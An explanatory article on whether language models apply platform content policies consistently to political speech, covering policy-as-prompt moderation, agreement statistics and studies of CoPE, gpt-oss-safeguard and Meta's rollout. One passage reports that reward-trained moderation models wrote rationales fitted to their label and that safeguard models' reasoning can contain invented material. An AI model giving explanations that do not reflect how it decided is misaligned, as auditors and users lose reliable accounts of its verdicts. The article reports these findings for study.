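# Can language models apply written content policies consistently to contested political speech?

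## How a language model applies a written policy, and what "consistent" can mean

In content moderation, people and software compare posts with an online platform's written rules and reach a verdict on each post, such as keep or remove. Platforms have recently begun to give part of this work to large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. The platform gives the model its rules and a post, and the model answers whether the post breaks them.

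We can usually judge whether a model has classified spam or nudity correctly. Contested political speech means posts on political matters about which informed people applying the same policy reach different verdicts, so there is often no agreed answer to check the model against. We can still ask whether the model treats similar cases alike, but "consistent" has several meanings, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

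### Rules, reviewers and classifiers

The rules that users can see are only part of a platform's written policy. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* page, one chapter of the public standards for Facebook and Instagram, bans direct attacks on people over characteristics such as race, religion or sex. Reviewers work from more detailed guidance. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) described training documents in which Meta had marked sample posts "Allow" or "Remove". "Migrants are no better than vomit" could stay up, but reviewers were to remove "Muslims make me want to throw up" because it accuses a group of causing sickness. Few readers would infer that distinction from the public page alone. After the article appeared, Meta told the outlet that one of the other samples was mislabeled. A reviewer who followed the document exactly would have repeated that mistake consistently.

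Software usually checks a post before any reviewer does. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, automated tools find and remove a large amount of violating content, often before anyone has viewed it, and send the posts they cannot settle to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. Reviewers can escalate hard cases to specialists inside the company. Meta orders the waiting posts by how severe the harm could be, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to be violations. According to Meta's account of reviewer training, reviewers have a search tool for the standards, a highlighter for slurs and pop-up definitions of particular words. Users can appeal decisions they think are wrong. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe much the same division of labour across the large platforms, with software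 coming first and people handling edge cases and appeals and, increasingly, labelling training data.

Most of that software consists of classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort posts. Policy staff write guidelines, annotators use them to label thousands of posts, and engineers train the classifier on the labelled posts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that engineers never give the classifier the policy itself. It has to infer the rule from what the labelled examples have in common, so engineers have to retrain it when the platform changes the rule.

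The social network Bluesky automates only some of its moderation labels. Its automated system applies fixed thresholds to scores from a commercial image classifier, so an image scoring 0.96 or more for self-harm gets that label. Bluesky leaves the labels "rude", "intolerance" and "threat" to human moderators. Most political quarrels that break any rule would fall under those three labels, so a language model would change that part of the work most.

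### Policy-as-prompt, step by step

The newer method, policy-as-prompt moderation, takes its name from *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025). The platform puts its written policy in the model's prompt (the text the model receives as input), and the model decides whether a post breaks it, without a labelled training set as an intermediate step. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) represents the input *q* as an instruction *I*, a policy *P* and the content *C* joined end to end. The model assigns a probability to each possible label. In the simplest case the labels are violation and non-violation, and the quantity of interest is the probability of "violation" given *q*. That probability also depends on the model's learned parameters, so different models can reach different verdicts on the same three texts.

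The policy is usually the longest piece. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted the words in four platforms' policies and split each policy into short definitions of the labels, the rationale behind them and detailed enforcement rules.

| Platform | Whole policy (words) | Enforcement details | Rationale | Label definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
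| Meta | 26,298 | 21,288 | 3,156 | 1,854 |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 5,840 | 1,993 | 2,810 |
| X | 9,412 | 6,321 | 2,668 | 423 |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 1,198 | 1,574 | 242 |

Meta's policy is almost nine times as long as Bluesky's, and four fifths of it is enforcement detail. These counts cover only published text, and Bluesky does not disclose the rules its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues built substitutes. They had a language model turn the image classifier's documentation into policy points and, for the labels that people apply, added phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. When a model and a platform's moderators disagree, they may have been working from different documents.

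The prompt also contains an instruction. Majumdar and colleagues instructed the model to act as an expert content moderator, examine the whole post, and give the single best-matching label with a confidence score from 1 to 5. *ModerationPrompts*, a public collection of prompts built on Bluesky's and Meta's policies, has the same general layout: a system instruction, then the policy, then the post, then the required answer format. Whoever writes the prompt has to make each of these choices, none of which appears in the policy itself.

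The post comes next, and the platform must also decide how much context to include with it. Majumdar and colleagues supplied each post's text and images without the surrounding conversation. The template in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* adds the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. This difference matters for political speech because a biography can act as a party cue, a label showing the judge which party a statement comes from.

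The model then returns its verdict, and it may also name the rule it applied. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built for this task, gives the developer its reasoning along with its conclusion. Majumdar and colleagues instead used a further message, sent after the verdict, to ask for a two- or three-sentence explanation and exact quotations from the policy. Quotations produced after a verdict justify it and may not reveal what led to it, but they do show which parts of the policy the model cites. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, Google's gemma4 never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules in the prompt, and Alibaba's qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. Some uncited rules are to be expected, since the policy also covers matters such as copyright and ban evasion that those posts would rarely raise.

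The platform decides what happens after the model's verdict. When Meta (2026) announced a wider move to AI enforcement, it said people would keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board asks the public how companies should handle appeals against such systems and how to test and audit them.

The method is attractive because a platform can change its enforcement quickly, by editing a sentence of its policy. OpenAI knew of two drawbacks when it released its model in October 2025. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still do better, and reasoning over a policy takes enough time and computing power that OpenAI itself used small classifiers to choose which content to examine.

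Palla and colleagues add five challenges. Someone has to convert a policy written for people into a prompt, and there is no direct way to check that the prompt preserves the policy's meaning. The prompt's structure and formatting also affect how models respond. Palla and colleagues use the term "technological determinism" for the risk that platforms will drift towards rules that models handle easily and away from the rules their communities need. Policy writers also have to learn prompt design, while engineers end up making policy. The fifth challenge is accountability, because after a bad verdict it is hard to tell whether the fault lay in the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it or some interaction of the two.

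Neumann and colleagues raise a difficulty that underlies all of these. A moderation prompt is one layer in a hierarchy of instructions, and the model developer's instructions take priority over the platform's. The platform may believe it is setting a hard rule when the developer's instructions can override it. They conclude that a prompt alone does not guarantee how the model will behave.

### An invented policy and three posts

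Consider an imaginary platform with a very short policy. Moderators remove posts that compare a group of people to animals, disease or filth. Supporters of a political party count as a group. Users may criticise policies. Three posts arrive:

- "Northern Party voters are a disease."
- "Southern Party voters are a disease."
- "The Northern Party's border policy is a disease."

Under this policy, the two posts about voters should be removed and the post about border policy should stay up. The posts about voters are a mirrored pair, meaning two posts that are identical except that the political side being attacked, or the side speaking, is swapped. The border-policy post uses the same key word as the first post and targets the same party, but it attacks a policy rather than people.

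Real cases are often less clear than these. "The Northern Party is a disease" could refer to the party's supporters, whom the policy protects, or to the organisation, which the policy doesn't mention. Two careful moderators could disagree about it. Researchers who study moderators on Reddit call a post a gray-area case if at least two moderators took opposite actions on it.

The invented rule closely resembles one on Meta's *Hateful Conduct* page, which bans comparing people to animals or pathogens on the basis of protected characteristics but allows criticism of immigration policies. Meta doesn't list party affiliation as a protected characteristic, so on a plain reading neither post about voters would break its rule. A model that had learned Meta's rule in training and applied it instead of the one in the prompt would keep both posts. It would treat the two parties equally while ignoring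 the policy it had been given.

### Kinds of consistency

Repeat consistency means that a model gives the same verdict each time it gets the same prompt and post. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the verdict can change between runs. Majumdar and colleagues set the temperature to zero to get deterministic results from the models they ran themselves, so their figures do not measure how often this happens. A platform that leaves the randomness on has to measure that separately.

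Wording consistency means that a model gives the same verdict when someone rephrases the policy or prompt without changing its meaning. The imaginary platform might change "compare a group of people to disease" to "liken people to an illness", or turn its paragraph into bullet points. "Northern Party voters are a disease" should be removed under every version. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter verdicts on the same content.

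Mirrored-pair consistency means giving the same verdict on both posts about voters. Of the kinds of consistency, it bears most directly on political fairness, and its test pairs need the most care to write. A pair is a fair test only if the policy gives no reason to treat the two posts differently. There is no such reason when the posts are about two invented parties, but there may be one when they are about real groups, because some insults have a history. Meta's page, for instance, lists particular comparisons, such as comparing Jewish people to rats, as examples of what it bans.

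Consistency between models means that two models given the same prompt and post agree. Majumdar and colleagues distinguish "decision consistency", where models choose the same label, from "judgment consistency", where they rely on similar parts of the policy. Given a crude insult to Christ, gemma4 chose "intolerance", citing an attack on Christians, and qwen3.5 chose "rude", citing the language. Both models flagged the post, so a yes-or-no tally would count this as agreement, but a user who wanted to appeal would have received a different reason from each model.

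Consistency between versions means that one platform reaches the same verdicts over time. Version drift is a change in verdicts caused by replacing or updating the model while the policy and prompt stay fixed. To users, it looks like an unannounced rule change. For example, the platform might remove the post about Northern Party voters in spring but leave up an identical one in autumn.

The flip rate measures all of these. It is the share of posts whose verdict changes under a change that should not matter, whether to the run, the phrasing, the party named or the model. Steerability is how much a model's verdicts change when the supplied policy changes. If the imaginary platform deletes the sentence that counts party supporters as a group, a steerable model should keep both posts about voters. A low flip rate alone does not show that a model is applying the policy, because a model that would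 return the same verdicts under any policy can also have a low flip rate.

### Why none of these is accuracy

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a reference the tester treats as correct. A model that removed every post containing the word "disease" would take down all three of the imaginary platform's posts, on every run and for both parties. Its flip rate would be zero, but it would be wrong about the border-policy post every time.

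Conversely, two versions of a prompt can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual cases. Palla and colleagues drew on a set of 2,115 playlist requests that moderators at a music platform had labelled, and ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with several versions of one policy. Accuracy was 0.7890 for a version with altered punctuation and 0.7897 for a more concise version, a gap that chance could easily produce. Yet the two versions gave different predictions for some of the same requests, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The model is now old and playlist requests are very different from party politics, but with any model, overall accuracy can stay the same while individual decisions change.

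If a post has exactly one right verdict, keep or remove, and two runs disagree about it, one of the runs is wrong. A flip rate of 10% on such posts therefore means that the two runs' error rates add up to at least 10%, an average of at least 5% each. A low flip rate doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate, since two runs can agree and both be wrong. The lower limit on error doesn't apply to contested posts that have no single right verdict, but a tester can still measure the flip rate on them because doing so requires no answer key.

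### Measuring agreement

The choice of statistic can greatly change the apparent result of comparing a model with a human moderator. Suppose the two review the same 1,000 posts and each removes 50, 25 of which both remove.

| | Moderator removes | Moderator keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model removes | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Model keeps | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They gave the same verdict on 950 of the 1,000 posts, so raw agreement is 95%. But of the 75 posts that at least one of them chose to remove, both chose to remove only 25, or one in three.

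Precision, recall and F1 treat the moderator's verdict as correct. Precision is the share of the model's removals that the moderator also removed, here 25 of 50. Recall is the share of the moderator's removals that the model caught, also 25 of 50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 0.50. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system cannot make up for missing most violations by being right about the few it catches. For example, on 1,000 random posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 for Bluesky's deployed system, which gives an F1 of 0.22. Google's gemini3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, for an F1 of 0.60.

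Statistics of inter-rater agreement, which is how often two judges give the same verdict, treat neither judge as correct. They usually include a correction for the agreement one would expect by chance. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 share one formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two statistics part ways over what "chance" is.

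Cohen's kappa compares how often two judges agree with how often they would agree if they kept their own removal rates but picked posts at random. If each removes 5% of posts, they would both remove a given post with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both keep it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so their expected agreement is 0.905. If they actually agree on 95% of posts, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47.

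Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. Expected disagreement is how often two verdicts drawn at random from all 2,000 would differ, which is about 9.5% of the time. Observed disagreement is 5%, so alpha is also about 0.47. Its practical advantage over kappa is that it works with more than two judges and when judges have skipped some posts.

Gwet's AC1 assumes that judges guess only on posts that are hard to classify, and that such posts are rare when one verdict dominates. It sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two judges' removal rates. Here π is 0.05, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095. With observed agreement of 0.95, AC1 is (0.95 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095), about 0.94.

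The same thousand posts therefore give a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.94, and the gap is entirely due to the rarity of violations. When two judges remove posts at the same rate, the chance terms of kappa and AC1 add up to 1. At a removal rate of one half, both terms are 0.5 and the two statistics are equal. As removals become rarer, kappa's term rises towards 1, because two judges who keep nearly everything will agree on nearly everything, while AC1's term falls towards 0. Kappa then depends almost entirely on the few posts that either judge removed, while AC1 gives close to full credit for the 925 posts that both kept.

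Two variations on the example show how much this matters. In the first, half of the posts violate the policy and the judges still disagree on 50. In the second, the moderator removes 50 posts and the model removes none.

| Case (1,000 posts) | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each removes 50, 25 shared | 95% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Each removes 500, 475 shared | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
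| Moderator removes 50, model removes none | 95% | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

A model that does no moderating gets an AC1 of 0.95, slightly above the model that found half of the violations. AC1 is still reasonable to report, because a few disputed posts can make kappa low even when two judges agree on almost everything. But for contested political speech, the disputed posts are the ones being studied, so a statistic that mostly reflects undisputed posts is of little use on its own.

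Real samples are at least as lopsided as the invented one. Majumdar and colleagues' annotators found violations in only 27 of the 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Before discussion, the two annotators agreed on 96.9% of these posts, but their 31 disagreements still outnumbered the violations. Their published kappa of 0.813 covers all 4,000 posts in the benchmark, including 1,000 that Bluesky had already labelled, most of which were real violations. For the random posts alone, kappa would have been near 0.4 if each annotator initially flagged about 27.

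## The case that models apply policy more consistently than people do

If two annotators working from one policy can disagree as often as Majumdar and colleagues' did, a large platform will struggle to get consistent verdicts from thousands of reviewers. Some people who think a language model would be more consistent used to run such teams. Dave Willner was one of Facebook's original moderators and later led trust and safety, the industry's name for this work, at OpenAI. Samidh Chakrabarti led Facebook's civic integrity product team.

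### Strict codes and tireless readers

According to Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, policy staff and escalation specialists can weigh a hard case against the platform's wider aims, but they work too slowly to review more than a tiny fraction of posts. Frontline reviewers and classifiers decide nearly all the rest, and platforms largely forbid those reviewers to use discretion. Policy writers therefore try to produce "black and white codes" that any two reviewers would apply the same way, and they keep adding detail as new edge cases appear.

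If a reviewer's job is to apply the written policy, their political wisdom is irrelevant, and the platform needs them to apply each rule to the thousandth post of the day exactly as they did to the first. People can't reread Meta's 26,000 words of policy before each decision, so they rely on memory and habit. A model receives the whole text every time, and it doesn't tire or become distressed. A platform that needs more capacity can run more copies of the same model, whereas new recruits may develop their own habits. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) made an early version of this case in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*. They expected a model to be easier to set up and check than a large labelling team, quicker to redirect, and able to stay consistent as the number of posts grew.

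Human labels can shift considerably when reviewers' training and workflow change. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half in one quarter, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the sample, though the new labels may well have been better.

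Models can also apply a policy change faster than human reviewers can. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, describes the usual process, in which policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Getting from the first few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and raises labelling costs at least tenfold. With policy-as-prompt moderation, an edit to the policy applies to the next post. OpenAI uses this flexibility when it launches products, often starting with strict policies and adjusting them as it learns what the real risks are. During an election, a platform could add a newly coined slur to its rules within hours, though a badly drafted rule would take effect just as quickly and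 on every post.

Inconsistent verdicts can be easier to trace to a policy's wording when they come from a model than when they come from two human reviewers, one of whom may have been careless. If a model reaches different verdicts under two wordings of the same rule, the policy writer can look for the phrase that caused the difference and rewrite it. The model may still be at fault, but the writer has a short list of posts to examine and can rerun the test after each edit.

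### Writing a policy for a model

Willner and Chakrabarti did not think a platform could just paste in its existing rules. They found the models of early 2024 brittle and prone to "lose the plot" in long instructions. They recommended six drafting practices:

1. Format the policy in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold type, and put key terms in bold wherever they occur. Models have met a great deal of Markdown in training.
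2. Order the categories like a series of sieves, since a model tends to put a post in the first category that fits. Common categories go first, which often means starting with what the platform allows. A category that is especially important to get right can move up.
3. Tell the model to reason step by step, and explain how each section relates to the ones before it.
4. Define each important concept separately, then use it to build the more complex definitions.
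5. Replace a broad "prohibited speech" section with narrower ones for threats, slurs and so on, so that it is easier to find the source of an error.
6. For each category, describe what falls just outside it as well as what falls inside, usually with the exclusions first.

Their sample hate speech policy shows how the fourth practice could help with political posts. It lists political party and political ideology as "non-protected characteristics". The model first checks whether a text counts as non-hateful, a category that includes any text with no mention of a protected class. "Northern Party voters are a disease" mentions none, so the model should stop there and leave the post up. If the imaginary platform wanted to protect party supporters, it would move "political party" to the list of protected characteristics, and the verdicts on both posts in the mirrored pair should change together.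 Willner and Chakrabarti found that without explicit lists, models often overlook some groups, such as those defined by gender, and protect others the writer never had in mind, such as hobbyists.

Willner and Chakrabarti based this advice on their own experiments and experience and published no scores with it. If the order of the categories affects the verdicts, an editor who rearranges a policy to make it easier to read may unintentionally change its enforcement. Willner and Chakrabarti acknowledged that policies drafted this way take a lot of work to maintain and can be so repetitive that people find them hard to read. They also considered general-purpose models too slow and expensive for live moderation, and hoped for smaller ones that specialised in interpreting policies.

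### Training a model to follow the policy it is given

Almost two years later, they and their colleagues released CoPE, a model of that kind. It has 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about 1% of the number its makers estimate for the largest models, and it answers in under a fifth of a second. It takes a policy and a text and returns 0 or 1, with no explanation.

The main risk with any such model is that it will ignore the supplied policy and apply a general idea of harmful speech. Chakrabarti and colleagues designed their training data to make that approach fail. They wrote policies that contradicted one another and labelled the same texts under each. One hate speech policy might ban even subtle slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. A model with one fixed idea of hate speech would mislabel many of the texts under at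 least one of these policies. For each subject, they started from a moderate policy and wrote four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects, they also made three to five small variations on each version, such as removing one group from the protected list.

This only works if each policy is unambiguous, so the team tested for unclear wording. They drafted a policy and had a language model paraphrase it. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, then labelled the same texts under both versions. People examined only the texts whose labels differed, identified the phrase responsible and revised the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

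The team tested CoPE on both texts and policy variations that it had not seen in training. These are the F1 scores in percent for CoPE, OpenAI's GPT-4o (already an old model by then), and a small general-purpose model from Meta.

| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Hate speech (Ethos, a public dataset) | 84 | 84 | 74 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | 49 |
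| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |

The scores are good evidence that training can make even a small model follow unfamiliar variations of a policy, but weaker evidence about wholly different kinds of policy, since the held-back policies were variations on the same families. On the one outside dataset in the table, CoPE's lead over GPT-4o disappears. The reference labels could also contain errors, because people checked only the texts on which SafetyKit's two labels differed. If the tool made the same mistake under both wordings, that mistake could stay in the data as the correct answer.

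For contested political speech, the choice of policies matters more than the scores. Chakrabarti and colleagues excluded any rule that depended on whether a claim was true or what its author intended, which rules out most policies on election misinformation and many on incitement. They also kept only policies that met the 0.9 threshold. They describe this threshold as agreement among people, although their procedure compares one tool's labels under two wordings. Even a policy that passes can leave a minority of texts in dispute, and many of those could be political posts. None of the seven subjects was political speech. The closest is probably harassment, where CoPE did worst, and the team could not tell whether the cause was inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject. They tested only in English and did no systematic fairness audit.

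Chakrabarti and colleagues see some value in the restriction because it forces a platform to spell out its criteria when it might otherwise assume that everyone shares its judgement. They also argue that researchers should ask how steerable a classifier is and how clear its policy is, but note that neither has a well-defined measure yet.

### OpenAI's and Meta's models

OpenAI took a similar approach with its two gpt-oss-safeguard models, drawing on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it had trained by rewarding answers that matched human experts' judgements on policy questions. To test how well the models followed supplied policies, OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label for every one. OpenAI's technical report on the two models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), gives the larger one a score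 of 46.3%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, then one of the company's leading general models.

These figures understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right on only 48% of inputs. OpenAI did not say how many policies it used, so nobody can convert the scores into an error rate for a single policy. It is more useful to compare the larger safeguard model with gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI made it from, which scored 32.5%. The extra training added almost 14 points, which supports the CoPE team's claim that developers can train models to follow a supplied policy better.

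The safeguard models write out their reasoning, which should make their decisions easier to check than those of a person who just clicks "remove". But OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret, so an auditor has to compare the explanation with the policy.

Meta's researchers studied repeat consistency more directly. They used reinforcement learning, which has a model answer the same prompt many times and makes the better-scoring answers more likely. With a few hundred examples, this often matched or beat ordinary training on tens of thousands. On one task, they measured how often at least half of a model's runs gave the correct label. Reinforcement learning raised this figure from 0.72 to 0.82 for a single run, and from 0.77 to 0.83 for 32 runs. Pooling 32 runs therefore added five points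 before this training but only one afterwards, because single runs had become more dependable.

The same study shows roughly how unstable an untrained model can be. The researchers ran Qwen3 8B, a small Alibaba model, six times on each of 677 examples, at three levels of randomness. Its verdicts varied on 61 of them, about 9%. (The share is approximate because the study's counts for the different groups of examples add up to slightly more than 677.) Those 61 examples were also the most useful for training. A model trained on them alone did about as well as one trained on the full set, with an F1 of 0.88 against 0.87.

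*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* also describes a way this training goes wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct labels, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the model increasingly produced rationales to fit the label. Moderation has no equivalent of a compiler for checking each step of an argument. The researchers added rewards for the length and quality of the reasoning, which raised one model's F1 on another task from 0.47 to 0.60. Even then, almost half of the items it flagged were not violations. The researchers did not name their three tasks, and the only check they describe in any detail, comparing two profile images, does not involve political argument.

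### What Meta has announced and deployed

In March 2026, Meta said it would move much of its enforcement to more advanced AI over the next few years. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools used large language models. Meta argued for consistency in much the same terms as Willner and Chakrabarti. It said AI would not replace human judgement but would help the company "apply it more consistently across billions of pieces of content".

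Meta reported that in early tests the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and that user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. It also reported that the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta said it would deploy the systems once they consistently outperformed its current methods. It said experts would continue to design, train and evaluate them, and people would make the most complex and consequential decisions, including whether to report someone to the police.

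None of those results concerns political speech. Whether an account belongs to the celebrity it names is a factual question that someone can usually answer. Success on such questions shows that the systems can spot patterns that reviewers miss, but it is weak evidence that they would give the same verdict on two insults aimed at rival parties.

The rollout was faster than "the next few years" suggested. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that language models had taken over about half of review requests by June and that Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Drawing on the same reporting, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, and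 that the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. The models may therefore have learned some of the human inconsistency they were meant to remove.

Since then, Meta has mainly reported that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. It gave these figures to the Financial Times in June, and *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a November statement that repeats them. The figures measure average accuracy, so they don't show how often verdicts flip. An average can also hide a decline in accuracy in a small category. Suppose reviewers get 10% of posts wrong, political or not, and political posts make up 2% of the total. If the models got 20% of political posts wrong, Meta could still report 13% fewer mistakes overall, provided errors on everything else fell by about 15%.

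Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced in a quarter. That percentage is low partly because it is a share of everything people posted, most of which nobody would think of removing. If people posted 200 billion pieces of content, a rate just under 0.1% would mean nearly 200 million wrongful removals. Meta plans to use AI to measure how common violations are. If it uses similar models to enforce the rules and measure the results, mistakes the models share will be hard to detect.

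Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well its automated moderation works. Meta says language models handle satire and changing language better than older classifiers do, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Employees told the Guardian that the automated systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down legitimate posts. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's report. The increase could reflect more takedowns, more people reporting them to the group, or both.

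Several political accounts faced restrictions in the autumn of 2026, but it is unclear how much those cases show about how language models apply written rules. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said the next day that its network security systems had reacted to an automated tool reading profiles and posts. If the later explanation is correct, the suspension did not involve a model judging the wording of a post.

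In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Bolsonaro's campaign later said Meta had treated it unfairly too. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat them equally and to explain how its AI tool handled content about each candidate. Prosecutors told the court that Meta had not fully complied, and that the errors differed between the candidates.

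## The case that each model draws its own line whatever the policy says

The argument is that if Meta switched from Gemini to Muse Spark, it would change what people may post even if its written policy stayed the same. Before a model is given any platform's policy, it has learned from a vast amount of writing about hate, harassment and extremism, and its developer has usually trained it further to recognise harmful text. It therefore has a prior, a tendency to judge posts in a certain way whatever the prompt contains. If the policy only partly overrides that tendency, two platforms with identical rules and different models will enforce different lines, and users won't be able to find the difference in the written rules.

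Political scientists met the same problem when they began using models to sort news reports. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, warned that a model given a researcher's detailed definition of "protest" might instead rely on the general idea of protest it had learned in training. This is hard to notice because the two lead to the same answer on most texts, so a tester needs cases where they conflict.

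Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tried to measure the prior by asking nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, then scoring how closely each answer matched the definitions behind six sets of labelled comments. On a given set, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to classify comments more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41. The correlation remained positive when the prompt included the definition, which is surprising if only the supplied text matters. But this result is only suggestive, because a more capable model might be better at both explaining toxicity and classifying comments.

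### Seven systems and no policy

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared where seven systems, all now old, draw the line. Four were general-purpose language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Two were moderation endpoints from OpenAI and Mistral, which score a text against fixed categories of harm. The seventh was Google's Perspective API, an older tool that scores toxicity.

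Fasching and Lelkes built their test sentences from parts. Each hostile sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of about 55 phrases, ranging from "are a plague on society" to "are too sensitive". Most then continued with one of 70 endings, which included vague hostility, demands for extermination and specific calls to action such as "Let's burn their building down". Every combination of these parts was used, giving about 960,000 hostile sentences, and positive and neutral sentences brought the total to about 1.3 million. Since every group appeared in the same sentences, any difference in a system's average scores for two groups must come from the groups' names.

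The groups included races and religions, but also homeschooled students, animal rights activists, Democrats, Republicans and "woke people", along with many slurs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. The systems were most consistent about sexual orientation, gender and race, and least consistent about education, interest groups and class. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' scores was above 0.2.

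These are the average scores for hostile sentences about two of the groups:

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | not given |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The systems in the table differ in more than overall strictness. OpenAI's endpoint scored lower than Perspective on "woke people" and much higher on Christians. A platform could correct for a difference in strictness by moving the score at which it removes a post, but no single adjustment would make these two systems agree. Uneven treatment of political groups could also amount to ideological bias.

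The scores measure different things, though, and they aren't verdicts. The endpoints' scores measure confidence that a text is prohibited, while the general-purpose models rated its severity from 1 to 10. Mistral's endpoint flagged sentences that scored above 0.629, and OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40. The general-purpose models' tipping points varied by group. Mistral Large began flagging at around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people" but only above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs. Fasching and Lelkes report averages and tipping points, which can't be converted into a flip rate between models.

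The systems differed sharply on some of the positive sentences. Most gave praise without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's endpoint scored them 0.02 to 0.03. The systems also split on praise that used a slur, as in "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was one for Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's endpoint averaged between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude treated the slur as harmful in itself, while OpenAI's endpoint gave more weight to the friendly sentence around it. Either rule could be reasonable, but the people running a platform would normally expect to choose between them.

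In this study, Fasching and Lelkes did not give the systems a platform's policy. The prompt for the general-purpose models told them to rate a text for hate speech from 1 to 10 and say whether it needed flagging. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately left out a definition of hate speech to see each model's own conception, and the endpoints use built-in categories in any case. The study therefore shows that the systems' default lines differ a great deal, but not that the differences would persist under a detailed policy.

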